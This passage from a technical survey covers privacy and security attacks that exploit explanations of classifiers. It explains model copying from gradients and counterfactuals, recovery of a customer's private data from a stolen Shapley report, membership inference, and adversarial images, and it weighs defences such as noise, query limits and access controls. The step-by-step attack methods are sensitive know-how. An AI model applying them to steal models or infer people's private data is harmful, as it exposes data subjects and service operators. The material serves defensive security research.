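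Decision trees are even easier to copy exactly. A tree compares features with fixed thresholds, for example by rejecting every applicant with an income below 43,500. If the service returns the smallest change that reverses the decision, an applicant with an income of 41,000 gets a counterfactual with an income of exactly 43,500, the threshold. Khouna and colleagues' Tree Reconstruction Attack uses such counterfactuals to recover whole trees and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Oksuz and colleagues report that in many settings it needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older attack on trees that doesn't use counterfactuals. Khouna and colleagues also tested whether the copy agreed with the original on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space, which is stricter than testing on typical records because those may never reach some branches.

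### Noise as a defence

A service can add noise to its explanations, but the noise has to be chosen with the attack in mind. Suppose the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each entry of the gradient (2, −1, 0.5). A single response is then nearly useless for estimating the third weight. But if the noise is new each time, averaging 100 responses reduces the standard deviation to 0.05. Fixing the noise for each input doesn't prevent this when the model is linear, because the gradient is the same everywhere and the attacker can average over 100 different inputs.

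The experimental evidence is mixed. SmoothGrad did not slow Milli and colleagues' attack. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test in which the defender altered the explanations with a method borrowed from adversarial examples. This changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Visibly altering a heat map may leave intact most of the information the attacker uses.

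Noise has worked better on counterfactuals. Ezzeddine and colleagues built a counterfactual generator with differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated noise so that no single training record has much effect on the output. Oksuz and colleagues report that agreement between the copy and the target fell towards the level an attacker reaches without counterfactuals, and that the counterfactuals remained partly useful. But differential privacy guarantees protection only for training records, so its effect on model copying is an experimental finding that a different attack might overturn.

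An operator can also return coarser explanations, which seems to help but doesn't remove the attacker's advantage. Oksuz and colleagues single out DTMEA, an attack on image classifiers, for its clean comparison between copies trained with and without explanations. In that comparison, heat maps and similar explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100.

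Query limits become less useful as attacks need fewer queries. A limit of 1,000 queries a day stops MEGEX in practice, but the Adult attack would finish on the first day. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that so few queries can look like normal use.

### Interpretable models that stay secret

In some fields, vague or noisy explanations aren't acceptable. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, argue that lenders need to give the actual reason for a refusal but will still want to keep their models secret. Their method, Faithful Defense, is for models made up of simple rules, such as "reject if income is below 5,000". An attacker who was given that rule would learn the label of everyone with an income below 5,000.

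Faithful Defense adds conditions to the explanation that the applicant also meets. For example, a 19-year-old might learn that the model rejects applicants aged 20 or younger with an income below 5,000. This is true but covers far fewer people. The method looks for the conditions that make the explanation cover the fewest training records, and it limits how many it may add to keep the explanation short. If an earlier explanation fits a new query, the service returns it again, so the attacker learns nothing new from it.

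Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets with up to three additional conditions. The attacker could send 2,000 queries and chose them in one of three ways, one of which was to change the features that appeared most often in earlier explanations. On two of the datasets, the method usually led to more errors in the attacker's copy than returning the original rule or adding conditions at random. In some cases the copy was about as inaccurate as one made without explanations. The advantage was less clear on the third dataset, which concerns loan approvals.

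LIME explanations sometimes protected the model slightly better after the first 1,000 queries, but only because they were often wrong. When Zhong and colleagues used the explanations as rules, LIME's wrongly covered between 3% and 20% of the applicants the model had approved, while those from Faithful Defense covered none of them.

This protection can mislead applicants. Someone who reads that the model rejected them for having a low income and being 20 or younger may wait until they turn 21 and apply again, only for the model to reject them under the same rule. Zhong and colleagues count the explanation as faithful because the lender could split the rule into one for people up to 20 and one for everyone older without changing any decisions. This is logically correct, but applicants usually want to know what would have changed the decision, and being older would not have changed it.

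Zhong and colleagues intend the method only to keep explanations from speeding up copying, not to prevent copying altogether. An attacker with enough queries can still build a good copy from the labels alone. The method requires the model to be a set of rules, so it doesn't carry over to image classifiers.

### Attacking the copy instead of the target

Some attackers want the copy itself, for example to avoid paying for the service. Others want a source model, which Miura and colleagues list as one of the two main purposes of model extraction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions copies of the object detectors in self-driving cars, which attackers could use to work out misleading changes to traffic signs.

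Once the attacker knows the linear model's weights, they need little more from the target. The input (0, 0, 0) has a score of 0.3, and the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. Lowering the first and third features by ε and raising the second by ε reduces the score by 3.5ε, so any ε above 0.086 reverses the label. The attacker can calculate this offline and submit the finished input on the first try.

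For an image classifier, the attacker would run projected gradient descent on the copy, or ADV2 if a reviewer also sees an explanation map. A stateful detector would receive only the finished image from this step. It would probably also miss the earlier queries used to build the copy, since they needn't resemble each other.

An attacker can also reuse the copy for all later attacks. Ilyas and colleagues' score-based attack took 4,910 queries on average for each CIFAR-10 photograph. MEGEX's 2.5 million queries would therefore be fewer than the score-based attack's total after about 510 photographs, if images crafted on the copy always fooled the target.

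Adversarial examples crafted on a copy won't always fool the original model. A copy can agree with the target on ordinary photographs and still respond differently to small changes, and gradients of separately trained classifiers often have little in common. A copy trained to match the target's gradients should do better, because it learns the property that the evasion attack exploits. Milli and colleagues and Miura and colleagues both measured how accurate their copies were, and Miura and colleagues also measured agreement with the target, but neither group tested adversarial examples from the copies on the original model. Without that test, 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries is strong evidence that gradients make a model easy to copy, but only indirect evidence that they make it easy to fool.

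## Reading another person's explanation

An explanation also carries information about the record it explains. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the report lists a Shapley value of +10 for age and −25 for income but leaves out the applicant's age and income. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, showed how someone who obtains such a report can estimate the applicant's age and income.

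The attacker first sends their own records to the service and learns how feature values relate to Shapley values. They then obtain the customer's report and use it to infer the customer's feature values. Luo and colleagues tested attackers with and without background data.

| Item | With background data | Without background data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Goal | Every feature value in a customer's record | The values of features that clearly affect the score |
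| 2. Model knowledge | None | None |
| 3. Prediction output | Not needed | Not needed |
| 4. Explanation acquisition | Shapley values for the attacker's own records (path P1) and the customer's report (path P3) | The same |
| 5. Auxiliary data | Records similar to the customers' | The range of each feature |
| 6. Query budget | 100 to 1,600, none about the customer | The same |
| 7. Permitted change | No closeness limit | No closeness limit |

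### Caller, data subject and attacker

While learning, the attacker calls the classifier with records that are invented or come from the attacker's own files. A bank employee may have requested the report about the customer, and the attacker obtains it later. Luo and colleagues suggest that a company might send explanations to an outside firm for analysis, or that customers might share theirs on social media. Companies and customers may both underestimate how sensitive the reports are.

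The attack is only necessary if the report omits the feature values, since a thief could otherwise read them directly. Luo and colleagues note that Google's demonstration showed Shapley values alone, while IBM's demonstration and the SHAP library showed the feature values too. DataRobot's response also includes them.

The attacker must also be able to query the model that produced the report. This is realistic for a service open to any paying customer. If only bank employees can query the model, an outsider would have to file fake loan applications and collect the explanations, which is slower and riskier.

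### Exact recovery from a linear model

For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i is

sᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ),

where wᵢ is the feature's weight and x̄ᵢ its average. If the weight for age is 2, the average age is 40 and the report lists 10, the customer's age is 40 + 10/2 = 45.

The attacker can work this out without knowing the weight or the average. They send one record with an age of 40, which gets a Shapley value of 0, and another with an age of 50, which gets 20. A Shapley value of 10 is halfway between these, so it corresponds to an age of 45. If the two records also differ in every other numerical feature, the same two requests reveal how each of those features relates to its Shapley value.

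In *AIモデルの説明可能性Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策* ("Evaluating the risk of attribute inference from Shapley values, and countermeasures"), Toma and Kikuchi prove a version that doesn't require the attacker to know the formula. The attacker fits a linear regression that predicts each feature from all n Shapley values. An attacker with at least n + 1 records of their own can recover the customer's record without error. The proof leaves out the condition that every feature must have a nonzero weight. A feature with a weight of zero always has a Shapley value of zero, so the report can't reveal that feature's value.

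Toma and Kikuchi confirmed the result on Adult, the census data from the counterfactual tests. With 1,600 records of their own, they recovered all 14 columns correctly.

Rounding limits how precisely the attacker can recover a feature. If the weight for age were 0.02 and the service rounded Shapley values to one decimal, the attacker could narrow the age only to a five-year range. Features with large weights are therefore easier to recover.

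### Non-linear models and sampled values

In a non-linear model, a feature's Shapley value can depend on the other features. For example, if f(x) = x₁x₂ and the baseline is (0, 0), each feature's Shapley value is half the product. The records (3, 4) and (2, 6) therefore both receive the values (6, 6), and an attacker who sees only the explanation can't distinguish them. In a decision tree whose only test on income is whether it exceeds 43,500, incomes of 44,000 and 90,000 get the same Shapley value when everything else is equal.

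Sampling adds a further error. Google's service averaged over at most 50 random feature orders, so the result varied from one calculation to the next unless the model was linear. In a linear model, a feature contributes the same amount in every order.

Luo and colleagues estimate how much a sampled Shapley value reveals about its feature as

½ log₂(σₛ² / σ_ε²) bits,

where σₛ² is the variance of the reported values across records and σ_ε² is the variance of the sampling error. If the first is 16 times the second, the leak is two bits, enough to place the feature in one of four equally likely ranges. The leak is zero only if the reported values are pure noise, in which case they explain nothing. The formula assumes normal distributions and ignores variation in the other features, so it probably overstates the leak for models in which features interact strongly.

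Luo and colleagues originally supported the attack with a theorem as well. They later found an error in its proof and replaced the theorem with the observation that no two different records in their experiments had the same set of Shapley values. The experimental results did not depend on the theorem.

### How the two attackers estimate a record

The attacker with background data might be a competing bank with similar customers. This attacker requests explanations for its own records and trains a small neural network to reconstruct each record from its explanation. In the experiments, the background data came from the same dataset as the victims' records, so it matched them better than a competitor's data probably would.

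The other attacker sends random records and estimates one feature at a time. To estimate the age behind a Shapley value of 10, the attacker takes the random records whose Shapley values for age are closest to 10 and averages their ages. If those ages are too far apart, the attacker makes no estimate. Luo and colleagues allow a spread of up to 40% of the feature's range, which is 24 years for ages between 20 and 80.

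Their "success rate" for this attacker is the share of features it estimates, whether or not the estimates are accurate. Toma and Kikuchi define success more strictly, counting a category only if it is correct and a number only if it is within a set distance of the true value.

### Tests on Google, Microsoft and IBM tools

Luo and colleagues used four types of model and six public datasets, which had 14 to 170 features and included credit card, hospital and insurance records. They deployed their own models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure and ran IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit on their own computer. The tests therefore show what the explanation software reveals, but they did not involve stealing reports from a real company.

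With 100 queries, the attacker with background data was off by an average of 10% of the feature's range. The attacker without it was off by an average of 14% on the features it estimated. If ages range from 20 to 80, these errors are about six and eight years. For a yes-or-no feature, an average error of 10% could mean that the attacker is nearly always right.

The table shows the share of features that the attacker without background data could estimate on Google Cloud, first with 100 queries and then with 1,600.

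| Dataset | Neural network | Support vector machine | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit cards | 59% / 80% | 56% / 96% | 45% / 59% | 47% / 75% |
| Hospital readmissions | 39% / 83% | 38% / 70% | 28% / 45% | 32% / 54% |
| Truck faults | 78% / 100% | 90% / 96% | 31% / 49% | 29% / 38% |
| Caravan insurance | 95% / 97% | 61% / 75% | 32% / 45% | 30% / 34% |

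More queries let this attacker estimate more features but hardly made the estimates more accurate. For the neural network on the credit card data, going from 100 to 1,600 queries reduced the error by only 0.03 with background data and 0.05 without, on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the neural network on Adult, the attacker with background data had an error of 0.077, compared with 0.193 for randomly drawn values. Random draws are a weak baseline, because an attacker with background data could guess each feature's median instead. The error from guessing medians is at least half that of random draws, or about 0.097. The attack therefore beats any fixed guess, though possibly by only a fifth. Luo and colleagues did not test an attacker who has the customer's score but no explanation, so the results don't show how much the Shapley values add to the score.

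Sampling gave customers little protection. For gradient-boosted trees on the credit card data, removing all sampling error raised the share of features the attacker could estimate only from 47% to 48%.

The attack worked on all three companies' tools. On a set of bank marketing records, the attacker without background data could estimate 88% of the neural network's features with IBM's toolkit, 93% with Microsoft's and 98% with Google's. For gradient-boosted trees, the shares were 34%, 34% and 60%. Luo and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the approximation that IBM and Microsoft use. They report 1,000 queries for this comparison, but several of the Google figures are identical to those from the 1,600-query test, so the number of queries may explain part of the difference.

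### Which models and features leak most

Luo and colleagues rank neural networks as the most vulnerable, followed by support vector machines, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. They argue that neural networks often respond almost linearly to important features, which brings them close to the case where recovery is exact. A forest of 100 trees responds much more irregularly. The ranking may not hold generally, because in Toma and Kikuchi's tests on Adult, the attacker with background data usually had the smallest error against the random forest.

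The evidence on features is clearer. Luo and colleagues created three datasets in which some of the 12 features determined the class and the rest were random noise. The attacker with background data had errors of 0.03 to 0.07 on the features that determined the class and 0.12 to 0.13 on the noise features. The pattern was less consistent in real data. In the hospital data, the feature most strongly correlated with the model's output had an error of 0.124, while another with a much weaker correlation had an error of 0.064.

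The attack is hard to prevent without making the report less useful, because the features that leak the most information are usually the ones the customer most needs to know about.

### LIME explanations and heat maps

Luo and colleagues believe that their attack is specific to Shapley values. On Adult, it had an error of 0.188 with LIME explanations, barely better than random draws. Toma's thesis summary, which has the same title as the paper with Kikuchi, contradicts this. Averaged over his tests, an attacker with 100 records of its own recovered 62% of features from LIME and 65% from Shapley values. With 1,600 records, the attacker recovered more from LIME (83%) than from Shapley values (77%). The two studies used different software and measures, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear, but an operator shouldn't assume that switching to LIME prevents leakage.

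Heat maps can reveal photographs in a similar way. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), researchers trained networks to reconstruct a private image from the classifier's prediction and explanation map. The reconstructions were significantly better than those made from the prediction alone. The Shapley tests did not include this comparison. Oksuz and colleagues report that the risk grew when the attacker had maps for several classes.

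### Whether services still return such reports

Luo and colleagues describe the three companies' tools as of March 2022. Google is now withdrawing its product, but DataRobot still returns SHAP values. Toma lists Microsoft Azure among the platforms that offer Shapley explanations, citing documentation from November 2023. IBM's toolkit is a Python package that companies can run themselves, so the risk doesn't depend on whether the large vendors keep their products.

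### Why query limits and private training don't help

A query limit has little effect on an attacker who needs only 100 queries. None of these queries concern the customer, and they needn't resemble each other, so a stateful detector would have little to detect. Restricting who may query the model is more useful, because an attacker who can't get explanations for known records can't learn how to read a stolen explanation.

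Differentially private training protects only training records, and the customer's record may not be one of them, since the bank may have received it years after training the model. The leak comes from calculating an explanation for that record, and it happens regardless of how the bank trained the model. Dropout, a training method that often reduces memorisation, even made the attack more accurate in most of Luo and colleagues' tests, probably because it made the model's response smoother.

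Luo and colleagues also consider applying differential privacy to the explanations, but reject it because any two customers would then have to receive nearly indistinguishable explanations. A strict guarantee would require this, but a service could add less noise, as Toma and Kikuchi propose but do not test. Noise is better suited to this attack than to model copying because a thief usually has only one copy of a customer's report, while an attacker copying a model can average many responses. In the linear example, noise with a standard deviation of 4 would leave the attacker's estimate of the customer's age off by about two years, but it would also make the customer's own explanation less accurate.

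Coarser explanations offer partial protection. Luo and colleagues limited each feature's Shapley value to 5, 10 or 20 levels, which weakened the attacker who lacked background data but hardly affected the attacker who had it. With 14 features, even five levels allow about 6 billion different explanations, so most records still get a unique one. Listing only the most important features hides the others, but the attacker recovered the listed ones just as accurately.

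Leaving a sensitive feature out of a model may not keep it private. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Duddu and Boutet that inferred race or sex from explanations even when neither was an input to the model, because other features correlated with them.

### Protecting stored reports

For stored reports, Oksuz and colleagues recommend authentication, access rights limited to what each employee needs, encryption, retention limits and a log of who opened which report.

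Encryption in transit protects a report from interception on its way to an outside firm, and encryption in storage protects it if someone steals the disk. Neither stops an employee with permission to open the report from stealing it, so the bank also has to limit how many people have that permission. A log doesn't prevent theft, but the bank can use it to identify which customers to warn.

Retention limits reduce the damage from a breach. A bank that produces 2,000 reports a week and keeps them for five years has about 520,000 on file, while one that deletes them after 90 days has about 26,000. Luo and colleagues go further and call for a "right to be forgotten" for explanations. A bank may have to keep some reports in case a customer disputes a decision, but it could store these separately with tighter access controls.

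Deleting a report doesn't help if the attacker already has a copy. Switching off the old model may help if the attacker hasn't yet queried it, because a retrained model will generally produce different Shapley values, which makes the old report harder to interpret.

Oksuz and colleagues class access and retention controls as proposals because nobody has tested them against this attack. These are ordinary security measures that very likely make theft harder, but they don't cover a customer who posts the report online. The bank can reduce that risk by giving customers the main reasons in words and keeping the exact Shapley values in its own files.

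## The cases compared

The table below gives one example attack for each of the seven cases. AttaXAI represents attacks in which the attacker sees both scores and maps, and Milli and colleagues' gradient matching represents attacks that copy a model.

| Attack | 1. Goal | 2. Model knowledge | 3. Prediction output | 4. Explanation | 5. Auxiliary data | 6. Queries to the target | 7. Permitted change |
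| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADV2 | Chosen label and chosen map | Everything, including the interpreter | Computed on a copy | Computed on a copy | The photograph | None | 8 levels per colour value |
| Score-based attack (Ilyas) | Chosen label | None | Every class's probability | None | The photograph | Up to 1 million | 13 levels per colour value |
| QuScore | Any wrong label, same map | Type of interpreter | Every class's probability | From a source model (P2) | The photograph; a source model with the same training data | Up to 50,000 | 8 levels per colour value |
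| AttaXAI | Chosen map, same scores | None | Every class's score | A map for every query (P1) | The photograph; an image with the desired map | 50,000 | No limit |
| XSub | Any wrong label | None | Label | A value for every pixel (P1) | The photograph; images of other classes | One per photograph, after preparation | K pixels, by any amount |
| Gradient matching (Milli) | A copy of the model | The architecture, in the main tests | The model's output | The signed input gradient (P1) | Up to 10,000 images, or none | 1 to 10,000 | No limit |
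| Shapley inference (Luo) | Another person's data | None | Not needed | The attacker's own reports (P1) and the victim's (P3) | Similar records, or only feature ranges | 100 to 1,600 | No limit |

The papers on the score-based attack, QuScore and AttaXAI all use the term "black-box", but their threat models have only the prediction output in common.

In all seven rows, the attacker can change inputs but not the service itself. Noppel and Wressnegger also describe attackers who alter the model or the whole system around it. An attacker who alters the model must keep its accuracy close to the original's, or make it agree with the original on nearly all inputs, so that tests before deployment don't reveal the change. The backdoor version of XSub comes close to this kind of attack.

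### Why the cases can't be ranked

These attackers can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, because each has information that another lacks. The ADV2 attacker knows every parameter, but couldn't learn a particular customer's income from the parameters of a bank's model. The Shapley attacker can estimate that income from a stolen report without knowing any parameters. AttaXAI's attacker sees a map for every query. QuScore's attacker never sees the target's map but has a source model, which AttaXAI's attacker lacks.

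The linear model with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0.3 shows the same problem on a small scale. Suppose one caller receives labels and signed gradients, another receives only scores, and both send the input (0, 0, 0). The gradient caller learns all three weights, but learns from the label only that b is above zero. The score caller learns that b is 0.3 but nothing about the weights.

Each caller can get the missing information with more queries. The score caller needs three more. The gradient caller can find b to within 0.01 in about seven queries by searching for the point where the label changes, if they know that b lies between 0 and 1. But for a 224-pixel photograph, the score caller would need 150,529 queries to measure a single gradient. How much the missing information matters therefore depends on the query budget.

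### When one threat model contains another

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, propose a formal way to compare what attackers know. They treat each source of information as an oracle that takes a query and returns an answer. Oracle O₁ dominates oracle O₂, written O₂ ⊏ O₁, if an efficient calculation can turn O₁'s answer into O₂'s for every input. Scores dominate labels because the caller can pick the class with the highest score. Parameters dominate scores because anyone who has them can run the model. The exact architecture dominates a list of possible architectures that includes it.

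If neither oracle dominates the other, an attacker with access to both has a combined oracle that returns both answers. Fenaux and Kerschbaum order the attacker's information separately in four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and any defence. One attacker's knowledge therefore contains another's only if it is at least as good in every category.

The framework has no oracle for explanations, but the same rule can cover them. A signed gradient dominates a map of absolute values, and a detailed map dominates a coarse one made by averaging its blocks. Scores and gradients don't dominate each other. A complete list of exact SHAP values, together with the base value, dominates the score, because they add up to it. Even without the base value, the list shows how much the score changes from one query to the next, so a service that returns full SHAP values conceals very little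 by hiding its scores.

The rule compares only the answers, so it ignores the number of queries. It would rank an attacker with ten scores above one with a million labels, although ten scores are of little use for estimating a gradient. To compare complete threat models, we also have to check that the stronger attacker has at least as many queries and at least as much freedom to change the input. By that test, even ADV2's threat model doesn't contain the score-based attack's, because ADV2 limits the change to 8 levels and the score-based attack allows 13.

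If one threat model contains another and the goal is the same, any attack that works for the weaker attacker also works for the stronger one, who can ignore the additional information. A defence that stops everything the stronger attacker could try also stops the weaker one. If neither model contains the other, we can't draw definite conclusions about one from a result for the other.

### How close transfer attacks come to full access

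Fenaux and Kerschbaum also used their categories to compare published attacks on image classifiers. They narrowed 83 papers, mostly from 2022 and 2023, down to 20 and compared the reported success rates of untargeted attacks. On undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best transfer attack succeeded on 92.6% of images on average, 7.3 percentage points below the best white-box attack. On ImageNet, the best transfer attack averaged 93.5%.

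These transfer attackers had the target's training data and knew at least part of its training procedure, but did not have its parameters. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that such information can largely make up for not knowing the model. They also say that papers on transfer attacks usually assume the attacker knows the training procedure without listing this as an assumption. Even Mądry and colleagues' well-known paper on adversarial training calls three of its attacks "black-box", although Fenaux and Kerschbaum classify all three as giving the attacker the original training data and training function.

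The success rates are only roughly comparable because the attacks had different limits on how much they could change an image. The rates also include images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, about a quarter of the images for the ImageNet classifiers. Information alone doesn't guarantee success, since two other ImageNet transfer attacks with the same information averaged only 72% and 80%.

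The transfer and white-box attacks were tested on different defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, so their similar average success rates (47.5% for the transfer attack and about 42% for two white-box attacks) are weak evidence that transfer is as effective as full access. Four of the five classifiers in the transfer test used the same type of defence, and the attack succeeded on 41% to 52% of images. The fifth used Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which reduced the success rate to 21.6%, and that classifier mislabelled 12.9% of the images even without an attack.

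### Measuring what the explanation adds

The table lists what each attacker receives, but not how much it helps them. Oksuz and colleagues write the contribution of an explanation as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q),

where A is the attack, M measures its performance, o is the prediction output, e is the explanation, K is everything else the attacker knows, and Q is the query budget. Only e may differ between the two terms. If M measures an error, the sign is reversed. Researchers can also fix the success rate and compare how many queries each version needs.

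A study of membership inference shows how easily researchers can overestimate Δ. The attacker has a photograph and wants to know whether it was in the target's training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick had found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) that gradient-based explanations can reveal this, because they contain information about an input's distance from the decision boundary.

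In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues first tested how much explanations helped an existing type of attack identify training images. On CIFAR-100, they made almost no difference. When wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 other images, the attack identified 0.5% of the training images using only the model's output, and between 0.3% and 0.6% when it also used one of seven types of explanation.

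They then designed a new attack based on the idea that a classifier depends more heavily on the important parts of images it was trained on. The attacker requests an explanation map, replaces the most important pixels with values close to those of their neighbours, and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. The attacker repeats this for increasing shares of the pixels, then does the same starting with the least important ones. For training images, confidence should fall faster when the important pixels are replaced first.

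To learn what these patterns look like, the attacker trains a shadow model, a stand-in for the target, on similar data. The attacker knows which images the shadow model was trained on, so they can train a small network to tell training images from others. Liu, Wu and colleagues call this setting black-box, although in the main tests the attacker also knows the target's architecture.

The new attack identified 5.0% of the training images when it used Grad-CAM maps and 5.2% when it used SmoothGrad, about ten times as many as the older attack. In a test of 20,000 photographs, half of them from the training set, the attacker would correctly flag about 500 training images and wrongly flag only ten others.

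The explanation does not account for the whole increase from 0.5% to 5.0%. Oksuz and colleagues also report testing a version that divided the image into segments and altered them without using an explanation. This version also did substantially better than the older attacks, so part of the improvement came from querying the classifier with altered copies of the photograph. If it identified, say, 3% of the training images, the explanation would contribute two percentage points instead of 4.5.

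The choice of measure matters too. Explanations seem to raise the AUC of the older type of attack on CIFAR-100 from 0.718 to between 0.777 and 0.843. But the versions with explanations also used the classifier's loss on the photograph, which may explain much of the apparent benefit. A simpler attack that used only the loss had a balanced accuracy of 0.755, within the range of 0.712 to 0.775 for the versions with explanations.

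Oksuz and colleagues report a result from *Explanations Leak* (2026) in which counterfactuals made a larger difference. In a test on EEG recordings, adding them to a membership attack raised its accuracy from 58% to 77%.

### Which cases have a matched baseline

Among the seven cases, model copying has the best baselines. Milli and colleagues compared copying with and without gradients under nearly matched conditions. Miura and colleagues reran the older attack, DFME, with closely matched architectures and training choices, as Oksuz and colleagues note.

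The score-based attack uses no explanation, so it needs no explanation-free baseline and can serve as one for other attacks. The experiments on ADV2, QuScore, AttaXAI, eXIAA and XSub don't include a version of the attack with only the explanation removed.

Luo and colleagues' tests don't compare explanations with predictions, but Duddu and Boutet made that comparison when they inferred race and sex. Oksuz and colleagues report that explanations alone worked better than predictions alone, and that using both didn't consistently improve on explanations alone and sometimes made the results worse. This suggests that an explanation can reveal private data that the prediction does not.

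### What a query count leaves out

A matched baseline holds the query budget Q fixed, but the number of model runs per query can differ greatly between explanation methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list how many times each method runs the model. A forward pass calculates the scores, and a backward pass calculates gradients. The table applies their formulas to a 224-pixel colour photograph and a classifier with 1,000 classes, except in the last row, which uses a record with 14 features. The sample sizes are examples.

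| Response to one request | Model runs on the server | Numbers returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | 1 forward pass | 1 |
| All scores | 1 forward pass | 1,000 |
| Grad-CAM map | 1 forward and backward pass | 49 independent values |
| Signed input gradient | 1 forward and backward pass | 150,528 |
| SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies | 50 forward and backward passes | 150,528 |
| LIME with 1,000 altered copies and 50 image regions | 1,000 forward passes | 50 |
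| Exact Shapley values for 14 features | 16,384 forward passes | 14 |

The amount of computation behind a response is a poor guide to how much it discloses. A signed gradient contains about 3,000 times as many numbers as the LIME explanation but needs only one forward and one backward pass. The Shapley calculation takes 2¹⁴ passes because it runs the model once for every subset of the features.

The attacker's query count also depends on who runs LIME. If the service returns LIME explanations, the attacker needs only one request. An attacker who runs LIME independently gets the same explanation but has to send the 1,000 altered copies as separate requests.

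Researchers therefore have to choose what to hold fixed. To measure how much explanations help an attacker whom the service limits to 1,000 requests, they should allow 1,000 requests both with and without explanations. But if each response includes a LIME explanation computed from 1,000 model runs, the attacker who receives explanations benefits from a million runs, while the baseline attacker gets only 1,000. Comparing the attacks at an equal number of model runs would show whether explanations give the attacker more information than ordinary predictions that use the same amount of computation. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting the number of requests, the size and precision of each response, the number of alternative explanations returned, and, where possible, the number of model runs.

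### What each operator choice removes

An operator can restrict several of these items. The table shows which attacks each choice makes harder and which it leaves largely unaffected.

| Operator's choice | What it removes | Attacks it hinders | Attacks it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return labels only | Scores (item 3) | The standard score-based attack, QuScore's search, AttaXAI as designed | ADV2, label-only attacks, QuScore's starting images; XSub and Shapley inference if explanations remain |
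| Return coarser maps | Detail in the explanation (item 4) | XSub, gradient matching, to some extent AttaXAI | ADV2, the score-based attack, QuScore |
| Return no explanation | Path P1 (item 4) | AttaXAI, eXIAA, XSub, copying from gradients or counterfactuals | ADV2, the score-based attack, QuScore, attacks with self-made explanations |
| Limit queries | Part of the budget (item 6) | The score-based attack, AttaXAI, MEGEX | ADV2, QuScore's first five queries, eXIAA, XSub, copying from a few gradients, Shapley inference |
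| Restrict access to reports | Path P3 (item 4) | Shapley inference | All the others |

None of these choices stops ADV2, whose attacker already has the parameters. The operator has little control over the attacker's auxiliary data, but can partly restrict the permitted change. For example, rejecting colour values outside the normal range would rule out XSub's most extreme settings.

Withholding explanations also makes Shapley inference harder. But if the service still returns scores, an attacker could in principle approximate Shapley values from them and use these values to interpret a stolen report. The operator would also have to protect stored reports.

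Restricting reports requires the operator to check who is asking. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues point out that legitimate users and attackers interact with explanations in similar ways but for opposite purposes. Their requests may therefore look the same. For example, a hospital could show the detailed map only to its own doctors and return just the label to outside callers, but this would not stop QuScore's starting images.

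An operator can also alter explanations instead of removing them. In DeepLeak, a study of 15 explanation methods, Oksuz and colleagues report that clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%. The explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. These results are promising, but they don't show that the same changes would prevent model copying or the reconstruction of private records.

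Switching to another explanation method is less reliable. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that methods that alter the input and observe the result are comparatively resistant to membership inference, though their explanations may describe the model less accurately. But Oksuz and colleagues report that in a CIFAR-100 test of Liu, Wu and colleagues' newer attack, the AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931 for all seven methods, including LIME and SHAP. The resistance that appeared in tests of earlier attacks seems to have largely disappeared.

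### Why protecting one output is not enough

MemGuard defends against membership inference by adding noise to the confidence scores. The noise is meant to confuse an attacker's program for recognising training data, but MemGuard doesn't alter the explanations. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested their attack on a service that used MemGuard and still returned explanation maps. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack's AUC remained between 0.872 and 0.885 with LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. An operator who tested MemGuard only against attacks on the scores could badly underestimate the remaining risk.

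Oksuz and colleagues attribute the result to the unprotected maps. This is probably part of the reason, but the attack also measures how the confidence changes across many altered copies of a photograph, so some of the signal may come from the noisy scores. Running the version without explanations against MemGuard would show how much the maps contribute.

Either way, the operator has to test the outputs together. If a service offers several types of explanation, an attacker can also request all of them and combine the results.

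### A sample threat-model statement

Suppose a company sells a service that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Clinics upload the photographs, and an insurer's doctor reviews the results before approving surgery. A clinic employee wants the service to label harmless moles "melanoma" so that the clinic can bill for unnecessary operations. All the figures in the statement are invented.

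| Item | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| People | The clinic employee is both the caller and the attacker. The data subject is a patient who knows nothing about the attack. The insurer's doctor sees the uploaded photograph, the label and the explanation map. |
| 1. Goal | The service labels a photograph of a harmless mole "melanoma", and the map still highlights the mole. An attack succeeds only if a new submission of the finished photograph produces the wrong label and a map whose IoU with the original map is above 0.5. |
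| 2. Model knowledge | The attacker knows from the company's documentation that the classifier is a convolutional network and the interpreter is Grad-CAM. They don't know the parameters, the exact architecture or the training data. |
| 3. Prediction output | Each response contains the label and the probabilities of the two highest-scoring diagnoses, rounded to two decimals. |
| 4. Explanation acquisition | Each response also contains a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map for the predicted diagnosis, with 16 levels of brightness (path P1). The attacker can't see other clinics' reports. |
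| 5. Auxiliary data | The attacker has the original photograph, 10,000 labelled photographs from a public collection, and a source model trained on them. None of these photographs were in the target's training data. |
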